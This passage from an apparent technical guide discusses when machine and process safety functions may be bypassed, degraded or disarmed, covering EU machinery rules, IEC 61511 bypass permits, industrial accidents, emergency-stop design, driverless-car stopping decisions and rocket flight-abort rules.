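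The wording is awkward because the two conditions apply to all the supervisor's commands, including the stop. Taken literally, they would prevent him from stopping a truck remotely once its camera had failed, which is when he might most want to. It is hard to believe that legislators intended this, and elsewhere the regulation requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop automatically when the picture or a protective device fails.

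The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving the orders. If the supervisor tells a truck to drive to its parking place and someone steps in front of it, the truck must stop without waiting for another order.

### Continuing for a limited time after a fault

Safety controls usually stop a machine when they detect a fault in themselves. ZVEI argues that this is sometimes stricter than necessary. Many safety functions have two channels, each able to do the job alone, such as two switches on a gate that can each stop a robot. If one fails, the other still works, so the robot could finish its current task or keep running until a repair. ZVEI calls this "degraded operation" and compares it to a tyre that lets a driver reach the nearest workshop after a puncture, at limited speed and over a limited distance.

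ZVEI adds that sudden stops give people a motive to tamper with safeguards, as the surveys of defeated safeguards also suggest. It points out that many two-channel systems only have to detect a fault by the next time the safety function is needed, so a machine whose gate stays closed for a month may already run for weeks with an undetected fault. ZVEI accepts that continuing to run after a fault has been found is different.

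The proposal strictly limits when a machine may keep running with a fault. A part of the control system that ZVEI calls the "decision-maker" must determine whether the fault is tolerable, and it must be at least as reliable as the safety function. Only a random failure in one channel can count as tolerable. The machine must stop for design errors and for faults that may affect both channels. According to ZVEI, current systems allow up to a week of degraded operation, but the machine must stop earlier if a second fault occurs. The machine must show the fault to the staff, and nobody may start another week without a repair. The manufacturer has to design all this in advance, so an employer can't introduce degraded operation after a breakdown.

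If the remaining channel fails dangerously once in a hundred years on average, the chance that it fails during a particular week is about 1 in 5,200. That figure assumes that the first fault doesn't make a second more likely. If leaking coolant ruined the first gate switch, it may be about to ruin the second. ZVEI recognises this and says that possible common causes should limit the period even where the calculated limit is longer. The proposal therefore depends on the decision-maker correctly identifying the cause of a fault, which is much harder than detecting the fault.

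ZVEI represents companies that could sell the extra diagnostics. Of the white paper's 13 editors, 11 worked for manufacturers and two for German accident insurance bodies. The insurers' involvement gives the paper more weight than ordinary marketing, but it isn't official approval. ZVEI said in 2019 that no standard described degraded operation.

Degraded operation does not meet the four conditions of section 1.2.5. The robot stays in automatic mode, nobody holds down a control, one movement sets off the next, and sensors still start movements. This would be unacceptable with the gate switch off. ZVEI would have to argue that the gate's other switch still protects it, so no one has disabled the safeguard and the four conditions don't apply.

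That defence is reasonable for a short period, but the rules require a failed component in an interlocking guard or a light curtain to stop the machine or keep it from starting. ZVEI maintains that degraded operation doesn't conflict with the protection objectives of the old directive, but running a robot for a week with a broken gate switch is hard to reconcile with the regulation's wording. There may be more room to keep operating when the fault is elsewhere in the control system, for example in one of two relays that cut the motor's power. A manufacturer would need to settle this before selling the machine.

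The paper also describes two kinds of degraded operation that have no time limit and are harder to defend. In one, additional measures such as trained staff, protective equipment or warning tape make up for the weakened safety function. ZVEI lists the tape as an additional guard, but the regulation requires guards to be robust, securely held in place and not easy to bypass. Tape meets none of these requirements, and the other measures depend on people's behaviour for as long as the machine runs.

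In the other kind, the machine activates another safety function. ZVEI suggests, for example, that if a protective device fails, the machine could make its dangerous movements only at creep speed. Here the safeguard may be gone completely, so the four conditions do apply, and creep speed alone doesn't satisfy them. If the technician's gate no longer stops the robot, the robot must stop when she lets go of the switch, even at creep speed.

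## Bypassing a protective function while the process runs

A chemical plant may run for days without one of its shutdown functions, whereas a robot has to stop if the switch on its gate breaks. Each shutdown function has a sensor, a controller and a device that acts on the process. A high-level function, for example, shuts off the pump before a tank overflows. Together, a plant's shutdown functions make up its safety instrumented system.

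Many plants run for months or years between planned outages. A protective function that rarely has to act can fail without anyone noticing, so technicians have to test it between outages. While they test the only high-level sensor on a tank, it can't protect the tank. Stopping the plant for each test or repair would mean restarting it each time, with temperatures and levels far from normal.

Designers can reduce the need for bypasses by adding redundancy. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety, recommends enough redundancy that planned tests can wait until the process is shut down. Redundancy also helps when a test can't wait. If a tank has three level sensors and any two can stop the pump, a technician can test one while the other two protect the tank.

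### What IEC 61511 requires

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, listed in iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016*, deals with bypasses mainly in clause 11.8, which covers design for testing and repair, and clause 16.2, which covers operation.

According to a paraphrase of clause 16.2.3 by Instrumentation Tools, a training website, the plant must show through a hazard analysis that compensating measures reduce the risk enough, and must set limits on how long the bypass lasts and on process conditions such as pressure. Operators need to know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last.

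The best compensating measure is another working device that does the same job. Without one, a person usually has to take over. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to the American committee on these systems since 1994, says that person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act, and what to do then. Plant staff also have to check that there is enough time to act. If a tank would overflow four minutes after its level passes the limit, an operator who looks at the gauge every ten minutes cannot be relied on to prevent the overflow.

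Clause 11.8.6 restricts "forcing", which means using the engineering software to hold a signal at a chosen value whatever the sensor measures. If a technician forces the level signal to 50%, the controller registers a half-full tank even when the tank is overflowing. Marszal reads the standard as allowing forcing only for maintenance, and only with written procedures and restricted access. The plant should also check whether the same signal feeds the operator's screen, because if it does, the operator who is supposed to replace the function will see the forced value instead of the real level.

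### How long a bypass may last

Clause 11.8.4 requires the plant to define a maximum time in bypass, but Marszal quotes no figure from it. He recommends using the repair time engineers assumed when calculating the function's reliability, or the assumed test duration if the bypass is for a test. This assumed repair time is often 72 hours. Marszal says the figure comes from letting a device that fails at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday wait for the day shift on Monday.

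The three days in the earlier tank example are therefore based more on the length of a weekend than on the properties of the tank. Three days doesn't suit every function, because the same bypass adds more risk, relative to normal running, when the function is usually very reliable.

Process Improvement Institute's *Using Time At Risk to set time limit for bypassing an IPL* (2022), a consultancy's poster, offers a way to adapt the limit to the function. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works whether or not the others do.) Engineers usually know failure probabilities only to about the nearest power of ten, so the poster accepts anything between 0.032 and 0.32 for a function rated at 0.1. If demands come at most once a year, the time in bypass can use up the rest of that range:

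| Rated probability of failure | Upper end of the range | Bypass time per year | Average, including the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 73 days | about 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 7.3 days | about 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 17.5 hours | about 0.003 |

This is useful as an outer limit, and it shows why a plant shouldn't write "72 hours" on every permit. But 73 days is a long time to go without a protective function, and a yearly average doesn't show that the function offers no protection on those days. The range also allows for uncertainty in the estimates, so a plant that uses all of it for bypasses has no margin left if a sensor turns out worse than its rating. The plant should use the repair time in the reliability calculation if that is shorter.

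### Norway's offshore rules

*§ 26 Safety systems*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, requires companies to decide in advance which measures and restrictions will apply if someone overrides or disconnects a safety system. Companies must put these in place as quickly as possible when that happens. The rule also covers "other impairment", so a detector that fails by itself requires the same response as one that a technician switches off.

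Choosing the compensating measures in advance is the most valuable part, because a company that is not under pressure can still decide that losing the gas detectors means stopping all welding. A supervisor who has to choose during a night shift, with the welders halfway through a job, will be tempted to find a cheaper measure.

Havtil's guideline to the rule says that the measures must be relevant and in proportion to the protection the company has lost. Its examples include reducing activity and shutting down completely. A measure can reduce some risk and still fail this test, as when a company adds fire extinguishers to make up for lost gas detection.

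The relevant staff must also know the status of all safety systems at all times, and the central control room must have this information for active systems. The section sets no maximum time for a bypass, so IEC 61511 is more specific on that point. The guideline refers companies to two documents for electronic systems: IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, and an industry guideline.

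### The permit, step by step

Plants usually apply these rules through a written permit. The steps below combine the standard's requirements with common industry practice, using the tank's high-level sensor as the example.

1. The technician requests the bypass in writing, gives the sensor's tag number and describes how he will bypass it. This catches confusion between similar equipment before he touches anything.
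2. He gives the reason and explains why the work can't wait for an outage. A sensor that stops the pump every night may be responding to a real fault in the level control, and then the plant should repair the control.
3. An engineer lists the hazards that the function guards against, along with anything else that uses the same sensor or switch. This catches side effects, such as a second alarm that will also go silent, and other bypasses already active on the tank.
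4. The engineer chooses a compensating measure and tries it out. Walking from the gauge to the pump with a stopwatch will show whether an operator can really stop the pump in time.
5. Someone with no stake in finishing the job approves the permit after checking the state of the plant. CCPS advises caution in authorising a bypass while the plant is unstable, and the people trying to stabilise it are badly placed to judge.
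6. The permit states the hour at which the bypass ends. "Until repaired" would let a late delivery decide how much risk the plant takes.
7. A light or alarm in the control room shows that the function is off, and a tag marks the sensor. This protects everyone who would otherwise rely on the function.
8. At each shift change, the outgoing operator goes through the active bypasses with the incoming one, who accepts the job of watching the gauge by name. Otherwise the compensating measure goes home with the first shift.
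9. Before removing the bypass, the technician checks that the sensor shows a normal level, because a false high reading would stop the pump at once. He then removes every wire and forced value, and a second person checks.
10. The technician simulates a high level and confirms that the pump stops. This catches a new sensor with the wrong range, or a closed valve between the sensor and the tank, either of which can look normal on the screen.
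11. The supervisor closes the permit after seeing the test result and records how long the function was off. This catches jobs that everybody believes somebody else has finished.

People are most likely to skip the test in step 10, since the repair is over and the plant is running. Sometimes they can't complete it because stopping the pump would upset the process. IEC 61511 allows testing in parts, as Marszal explains, so the technician can check everything up to the signal that would stop the pump and test the pump itself at the next outage. The permit should record what wasn't tested. The omission is minor if the technician replaced only the sensor, but if he worked on the pump's relay, he has left out the most important test and the supervisor shouldn't close the permit.

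The original approval assumed a short bypass, so whoever decides on an extension should consider the total time, not just the extra days. The decision should go to someone more senior than the first approver and include a fresh check of the hazards and the compensating measure, including whether the operator has actually kept up his watch. The applicant also needs a firm date for the missing part and a plan for shutting down safely if the extension is refused, because without that plan nobody can realistically refuse it.

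### Formosa Plastics, 2004

A plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC in large reactors from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut while the reactor's pressure was above 10 psi. *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, describes how an operator bypassed the interlock.

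The bypass had a legitimate emergency use. If a reactor overheated and other steps failed, operators were to relieve the pressure by connecting it to an empty reactor through the bottom valves. By then the pressure would be well above 10 psi, and the interlock would hold the valve shut. So the previous owner, Borden Chemical, provided an air hose with quick-connect fittings that opened the valve directly. A supervisor had to authorise its use but didn't have to be present.

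On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator cleaning reactor D306 had to drain the wash water. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that he probably went by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi, and its valve wouldn't open. If he believed he was at D306, he would probably have assumed the valve was stuck. He had no radio, and the pressure readings were upstairs. He connected the hose without asking the supervisor.

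About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. Five workers died, including the operator, and three suffered serious injuries. Nothing showed the others that he had bypassed the interlock, so they probably took the release for a malfunction. Some stayed at the reactor controls for up to five minutes trying to reduce the pressure, when they should have left the building.

The missing condition was independent approval that the operator couldn't skip. He thought he was dealing with a faulty valve, not applying for a bypass, so he had no reason to imagine that a supervisor would refuse. A time limit wouldn't have helped, because the reactor began to empty as soon as the valve opened. Under the definitions used here, he defeated the interlock with equipment provided for an authorised bypass.

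The owners had several warnings. In 1992 a hazard analysis recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the override require a supervisor's key. Nobody carried out either recommendation. About two months before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and caused a smaller release. Managers retrained the staff and set a deadline of 1 April for a new design. They met several times, couldn't agree on a design and left the hoses where they were.

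After the explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants introduced permits that required a manager's signature, alternative safeguards and a review every 24 hours. The investigators believed that such a policy, combined with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the accident. The physical control would have mattered more than the policy, because the plant already required permission and two operators had ignored that rule within about sixty days.

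Even a two-lock system can fail if the second keyholder hands over the key without checking where it will be used. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, two locks secured each bottom valve, with one key for the cleaning operator and one for the control room. In May 2005 the control room operator gave his colleague the second key without leaving the room or checking which reactor he was at. The colleague went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and transferred its contents, which caused another release.

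### Bayer CropScience, 2008

At Bayer's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, a vessel called the residue treater broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide that gives off heat as it decomposes. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to about 135 °C before feeding in the residue. If the vessel is cold, the methomyl accumulates instead of decomposing as it arrives, and later it can all decompose at once.

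Two interlocks kept the feed valve shut, one until the vessel was hot enough and the other until liquid was circulating through the vessel. During a restart in August 2008, the programmers of a new control system had left the circulation interlock bypassed, and operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them were used to doing. They were evidently able to do so even though, according to the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, overriding a safety interlock took a password that the control room operators did not have.

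The habit arose partly because the vessel's heater was too small, according to preliminary findings in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*. A bigger heater might have removed the reason to bypass the interlock. The staff also expected little methomyl in the system so early in the restart. They had opened a centrifuge upstream, found no methomyl crystals and wrongly concluded that the plant hadn't made any yet. The methomyl was there but hadn't crystallized, and the residue contained up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22% or so.

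A laboratory sample could have corrected the mistake. The procedure required operators to sample the treater, but they skipped this step. Samples from further upstream showed far too much methomyl, but the staff were busy with faulty equipment and didn't look at the results. So nothing replaced the interlocks, and nobody had assessed whether the plant could do without them.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator started the feed into the cold, nearly empty vessel. The two shifts didn't discuss it at the 6 a.m. changeover, and the day shift's outside operator didn't know the vessel was in use. The feed ran slowly all day. In the evening the temperature began to climb, and at 10:33 p.m. the vessel exploded. Two employees sent by the control room to investigate the rising pressure died. The authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

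*CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's release on its final report, calls the overriding of the interlocks a principal cause. The company had also restarted the unit with untested equipment and poorly trained operators, and earlier bypasses had evidently not led to an explosion. But an interlock on the feed valve is there to protect the start-up in which everything else goes wrong. Estimating how often the interlock will be needed during a bypass makes little sense, because every start-up with a cold vessel places a demand on it.

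The unit's monitors for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, had been out of order since May. During the fire, staff in the company's emergency centre assumed the monitors were working and would raise an alarm. Norway's rule on knowing the status of every safety system directly addresses this kind of mistake.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked Bayer to examine in its hazard analyses what happens if someone deliberately bypasses a safeguard (*Status Change Summary*, 2017). This is good advice for any plant, since an analysis that counts on an interlock is wrong if operators routinely switch it off. In its report on an accident at Kuraray America, the board (2022) again listed "Safety Interlock Disabling" among the safety issues.

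### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The passenger train was running with its automatic warning system isolated because of a fault. This system sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

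The driver had already passed two caution signals without reacting, and the isolated horn would have sounded at both. Keeping the train in service without that reminder had seemed reasonable because he could still see the signals, and the operating rules of the time did not rule it out.

The missing condition was a compensating measure. A second person in the cab could have called out the signals, or the train could have run more slowly. Instead, one driver did the same job at the same speed with less help. The train also carried a newer system that could have stopped it before the red signal, but that system wasn't switched on.

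An isolation can disable more than people expect. In 2015 the crew of a steam locomotive, *Tangmere*, isolated the same kind of warning system to get past an automatic brake application. This also disabled a separate protection system that brakes a train at a red signal, and the train later passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett. Nobody was hurt. Engineers list everything connected to a switch in step 3 of the permit to find this kind of link.

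### Signs that an auditor can count

A plant with a good bypass procedure can still run for months with half its protection bypassed. An auditor with access to the permits can look for five signs of this.

| Sign | What to count | What it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue bypasses | Active bypasses past their end time, as a share of all active ones | Nobody acts when the time runs out |
| Repeated extensions | Permits that managers have extended more than once | Spare parts or repair staff are short, or approvers never refuse |
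| The same function again | Bypasses of each function over twelve months | A faulty sensor, a poor design or a habit |
| Reliance on a busy operator | Compensating measures assigned to the same person at the same time | The measures exist only on paper |
| Missing tests on return | Closed permits without a test result | Some functions may still be off |

There doesn't seem to be an agreed threshold for any of these, so the trend within one plant is more informative than a comparison between plants. The reasons for the bypasses also matter. Twelve bypasses of one sensor in a year may be monthly tests, whereas three because of nuisance stops are a reason to repair it.

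Auditors are most likely to miss the fourth count, because each permit looks fine by itself. If five permits each ask the control room operator to check a gauge every ten minutes, he has thirty checks an hour on top of his normal work. He'll have the least time for these checks during an upset, when several of the bypassed functions may be needed at once. Auditors can find this problem only by reading the permits together, preferably for the night shift, when fewer people are around.

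A register with no overdue bypasses may also mean that people don't record them. At Bayer, operators needed no permit for their habitual bypass. At Formosa, a toggle switch could disable the gas detectors, and only its position showed that someone had done so. An auditor should compare the register with the control system's list of forced signals, then walk through the plant looking for hoses, wires and switches in the wrong position. An unrecorded bypass is more serious than several recorded ones that are a day overdue, because nobody has set a time for it to end.

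## When stopping is itself dangerous

The best argument for disabling a stop is that stopping can hurt someone. A robot that loses power may drop a heavy casting on someone's foot, and a driverless car that halts in a tunnel may cause a collision. An engineer who disconnects such a stop may be trying to protect people.

Clause 4.1.1.5 of ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not create additional hazards. It also requires the stop to work without further action from anyone, so an operator mustn't have to press the button and then run to support a machine's sinking arm. The function may also do more than stop the machine. For example, it may reverse two rollers that have drawn in someone's hand, because simply stopping them would leave the hand trapped.

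A stop that drops castings breaks this rule. Staff who have seen a casting fall will hesitate to press the stop, so it also breaks clause 4.1.1.6, which is meant to let people press it without weighing the consequences.

Disconnecting the button wouldn't solve the problem, since the casting would also fall in a power cut. Section 1.2.6 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation requires that a power interruption not lead to a hazardous situation, and that nothing the machine is holding fall. The machine therefore needs a gripper that stays closed without power, which would also make the emergency stop safe. Until the manufacturer fits one, the employer should keep people away from the load and leave the button connected.

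### Stop categories

Many complaints about emergency stops are about how abruptly the power goes off, which the designer can often change. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a trade magazine article, warns that people often confuse these categories with the emergency stop. A category describes only how the machine comes to rest. The definitions below follow *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor.

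| Category | How the machine stops | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the drives goes off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The control system brings the machine to a safe state, then the power goes off after a delay | Yes |
| 2 | The control system stops the machine and leaves the power on | No |

Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, calls category 0 an "uncontrolled stop", but it needs very little to work. A category 1 stop needs the drives and their controls to keep working for a few more seconds, so it may fail if the drives or controls caused the emergency. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set them moving again.

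A Category 1 stop can be faster than cutting the power immediately. A large saw blade may spin for a minute after the power goes off, whereas a motor that still has power can brake it in a few seconds.

### How likely must the danger be?

Someone who sees a possible danger has to decide whether to stop the machine before knowing if the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real. Stopping is the better choice if:

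*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × harm of a nuisance stop

The left side is the expected benefit of stopping, and the right side is the expected harm if there was no danger. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which someone should stop the machine:

*p* > harm of a nuisance stop ÷ (harm prevented + harm of a nuisance stop)

If stopping prevents a harm of 100, on whatever scale the assessor chooses, the thresholds are:

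| Harm of a nuisance stop | Stop if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% |
| 5 | about 5% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |

Suppose a worker thinks he saw a sleeve behind a moving robot arm, and there is a 10% chance that someone is there and will be injured unless he stops the arm. If the injury would be 100 units of harm, stopping has an expected benefit of 10. If stopping when nobody is there does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.9, and he should press the button. If it does 25 units, the expected harm is 22.5, and he should let the robot run.

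Nobody can tell 10% from 20% in half a second. People can follow the rule "if in doubt, press", but it is good advice only if a nuisance stop does very little harm. This is the practical reason for clause 4.1.1.6. The designer has to make the stop cause so little harm that nobody needs to do the calculation before pressing.

The calculation also shows why removing the stop is worse than keeping a bad one. Even if a nuisance stop causes a harm of 25, people should still press the stop whenever the probability of danger, *p*, is above 20%. If the stop has been removed, they can't press it even when they can see that somebody is trapped and *p* is close to 1.

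The "harm prevented" has to exclude the harm that stopping itself causes. If the danger would cause 100 units of harm but stopping always causes 25, stopping prevents only 75, and the threshold rises from 20% to 25%.

### Who should set the values?

The manufacturer should set the values during the risk assessment, while it can still change the design to reduce the harm of a nuisance stop. The person at the stop button shouldn't have to set them. The employer should check them before the machine starts work, because they depend on the site. A robot that falls over in an empty hall does little harm, but the same fall beside a packing table could be serious.

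Developers of an automatic stop set a threshold in the software for how certain a detector must be before it stops the machine, and they can get rid of nuisance stops by raising it. Uber's developers made a similar trade-off before one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Someone who isn't responsible for keeping the machine running should therefore approve the threshold and any later change to it.

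Lost production shouldn't count as harm in this calculation. If it did, a company could justify almost any threshold by citing the price of an hour's output. ISO includes damage to the machine and to work in progress among the things an emergency stop may avert, so preventing a financial loss can be a reason to press the button, though it shouldn't be a reason to leave somebody in danger.

The values will be rough, since there is no agreed scale for comparing a crushed hand with a bruise. But the assessor mainly needs to know whether a nuisance stop does a hundredth or a quarter of the harm it might prevent, and that is usually clear enough.

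### Robots that fall over without power

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. If a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors, the robot collapses in just over a second. A robot that weighs 70 kilograms and stands 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres as it falls. If its centre of gravity drops by 80 centimetres, it lands with about 550 joules of energy, roughly the same as a 70-kilogram sack falling off a table.

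No published ISO standard covers this problem in factories. According to the proposal for a new standard that BSI (the British standards institute) has put online, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under review. It will cover industrial robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by a component manufacturer in the working group, reports that work began in July 2025 and should take three years. The standard would then appear in mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and votes. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.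 The European version will not cover dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, which could make a fall much worse.

Committee drafts normally circulate only among committee members, so outsiders can't yet know which solution the standard will require. Designers have four main options:

| Response | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once (category 0) | Works even if the software has failed | The robot falls |
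| Kneel or sit, then cut the power (category 1) | The robot has little or no distance left to fall | It takes a few seconds, and the balance control must still work |
| Stand still with the power on (category 2) | The robot doesn't fall | Not allowed for an emergency stop |
| Keep people out of falling distance | Works whatever fails | Nobody can work next to the robot |

The second option looks best for most emergencies, but it is too slow for someone whose fingers are caught in the robot's elbow. The designer could have the arms stop or release their grip immediately while the legs lower the body. That isn't easy, because the robot also uses its arms to balance.

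A category 1 stop also needs a fixed delay, after which the power goes off whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. Otherwise a software fault could keep the motors running indefinitely. If the balance control has failed, the robot will still fall, so people have to stay out of reach unless the robot is light enough to do little damage. Heavy robots, at least, therefore need the fourth option as well as the second.

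If kneeling reduces the harm of a nuisance stop from 25 to 1, the threshold for stopping drops from 20% to about 1%. Disabling the emergency stop would not bring a comparable benefit, because the robot would still fall if its battery failed or somebody knocked it over.

EU law may be stricter than the draft standard. Section 1.3.1 of Annex III requires machinery to be stable enough not to fall during "any other action involving the machinery", and the EU expects manufacturers to provide anchorage if the machine's shape doesn't make it stable. A walking robot can't be bolted to the floor, though an overhead cable might hold it during tests. It is unclear how the authorities will apply this section to humanoids.

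### Machines that travel

The EU treats driving separately from other movements. Under section 3.3.3 of Annex III, the "travelling function" of mobile machinery is exempt from the general rules on stopping in section 1.2.4, including the rule that emergency stops stay available. The exemption makes sense because a loaded vehicle that stops as quickly as possible on a slope may tip over.

The European Union has a more demanding requirement, that self-propelled machinery be able to slow down, stop, brake and stay in place safely under all the loads, speeds, ground conditions and gradients the manufacturer allows. The driver must have a main brake and, where safety requires it, an emergency brake with its own control in case the main brake or its energy supply fails. A parking brake may also be necessary.

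Remote-controlled machinery has to stop automatically in four situations:

- the driver loses control
- the machine receives a stop signal
- the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part
- no validation signal, which confirms that the connection still works, arrives within a set time.

For autonomous machinery, a steering failure must not affect safety. This is hard to achieve by braking alone, because a truck that can't steer continues in whatever direction it was going until it stops. The manufacturer has to provide a second way of steering or make sure the stopping distance is always clear.

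The exemption covers only travelling, so a mobile robot's arm still needs an emergency stop under the general rules. ISO's emergency stop standard has no exemption for travelling, so a manufacturer who follows it will usually fit a button that also stops the wheels. Section 3.3.3 also does not allow an owner to disconnect a brake or a stop button that the machine already has.

Driverless cars on public roads mostly come under separate vehicle laws, but their designers face the same difficulty, because stopping in a motorway lane is often dangerous, even though stopping in a warehouse aisle is usually safe.

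### Driverless cars

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition". Standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineering association, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or pull over. Pulling over protects other traffic better, but the car has to keep moving to do it.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

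Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software didn't identify them as a person.

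In this case, the car had to choose between staying where it was and moving to a supposedly safer place. Suppose that moving with someone under the car would do 100 times as much harm as blocking a city lane for a while with nobody underneath. The car should then stay unless it is about 99% certain that nobody is underneath. It had just hit something it couldn't properly identify, so it was nowhere near that certain. Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep them stationary after such collisions.

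Staying put is sometimes the wrong choice for a driverless car. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. So many requests came in at once that the staff couldn't keep up. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, so most evidently coped. This is Waymo's own account, but the explanation is plausible.

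When Waymo designed this check, the harm of one nuisance stop probably seemed small, and it was small for a single car on an ordinary day. But the power cut stopped many cars at once, in streets that fire engines needed. Fifty cars blocking a district can do far more than fifty times the harm of one, because drivers can no longer find a way around them. A designer estimating the harm of a nuisance stop therefore has to consider events that affect the whole fleet.

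Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more quickly. This reduces the harm from blocked streets, but a car that enters a junction too readily may hit someone. Waymo could also keep enough remote staff on call for a citywide failure, which would reduce the delays without making the cars less careful.

Since 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has let emergency services order an operator to keep its vehicles out of an area. The operator then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it. The law would have helped during the power cut, but a car that has just hit a pedestrian must not drive off in response to such an order, so operators have to give the instruction to stay priority over the instruction to leave.

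### Disarming a rocket's flight abort system

US law allows launch operators to disable a rocket's emergency stop while the rocket is still flying. Many rockets carry a flight abort system, which shuts down the engines or destroys the rocket if it strays off course and endangers the public. Section 450.108(e) of the federal launch rules, in eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, sets out when the operator no longer has to abort a flight to protect people from a "high consequence event", such as a crash in a populated area.

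The operator must first verify that the rocket's critical measurements are in order, and the rocket must still be able to complete a useful mission. It must also be true that, for the rest of the flight, aborting would not materially decrease the risk from such an event and no "key flight safety events" remain. These are activities more likely than other parts of the flight to cause a failure.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, explains in *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) that towards the end of some flights, an abort no longer reduces the danger to people on the ground. But the abort system could still go off by accident and leave debris in orbit, so operators normally disable it shortly before the rocket reaches orbit. For landings, they may disable it before touchdown to prevent an accidental abort on the ground.

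This follows from the decision rule, because the threshold approaches 100% as the harm that stopping can prevent approaches zero. At that point there is no reason to stop, and an armed abort system adds only the risk of going off by mistake.

The FAA also explains how to test whether a decrease is "material". For each moment of the flight, the operator calculates how many casualties to expect if the rocket fails, first without an abort and then with an immediate one. The system has to stay armed as long as the first figure is above 0.001 and more than twice the second. With made-up figures, the test works like this:

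| Expected casualties without an abort | With an immediate abort | May the operator disarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.001 | No |
| 0.0015 | 0.001 | Yes, because the first figure is less than twice the second |
| 0.0008 | 0.0001 | Yes, because the first figure is below 0.001 |

The factor of two allows for uncertainty about where people are and how a rocket breaks up. The last row is harder to accept because an abort would prevent seven-eighths of the expected casualties. Disarming the system in that case is reasonable only if keeping it armed has a risk of its own. Otherwise, the operator should leave it armed, just as a plant should post an operator at a tank even when the remaining risk is tolerable.

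A rocket's abort system shouldn't disarm based only on the time since launch. The FAA recommends a "conditional limit", which the rocket passes only if its critical measurements are within the expected range. The operator sets this limit so that if a rocket has a failure that an abort could still make less dangerous, it doesn't pass the limit and its abort system stays armed. A timer on a factory bypass lacks this protection because it doesn't check whether the machine is working properly.

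While the system is armed, the operator must still avoid any abort that would endanger the public more than letting the rocket keep flying. Section 450.108(d)(6) in the eCFR requires the limits that trigger an abort to be designed to prevent this. For example, the FAA advises against placing a limit where the debris would fall on a busy shipping lane if another location would also work.

The hardest case is when the operator stops receiving the rocket's tracking data. The rocket may be flying normally with a broken transmitter, in which case destroying it would needlessly endanger ships and aircraft. But the failure that cut off the data may also have sent the rocket off course. Nobody can tell which has happened, so the operator works out in advance how long the rocket may fly without data, and the flight ends if the data haven't returned within that time. If the rocket is over a populated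 area at that point, the FAA advises waiting until a normally flying rocket would have passed it.

Operators have to include these criteria, with figures, in their licence application so the FAA can examine them long before launch day, which is the right time to argue about thresholds. The FAA also recognises a rule for aborting a flight that looks "obviously erratic", which leaves the decision to a safety officer's judgement. It considers this rule important for failures that nobody foresaw but doesn't accept it as protection against foreseeable ones, which gives the rule much the same role as a factory's emergency stop button.

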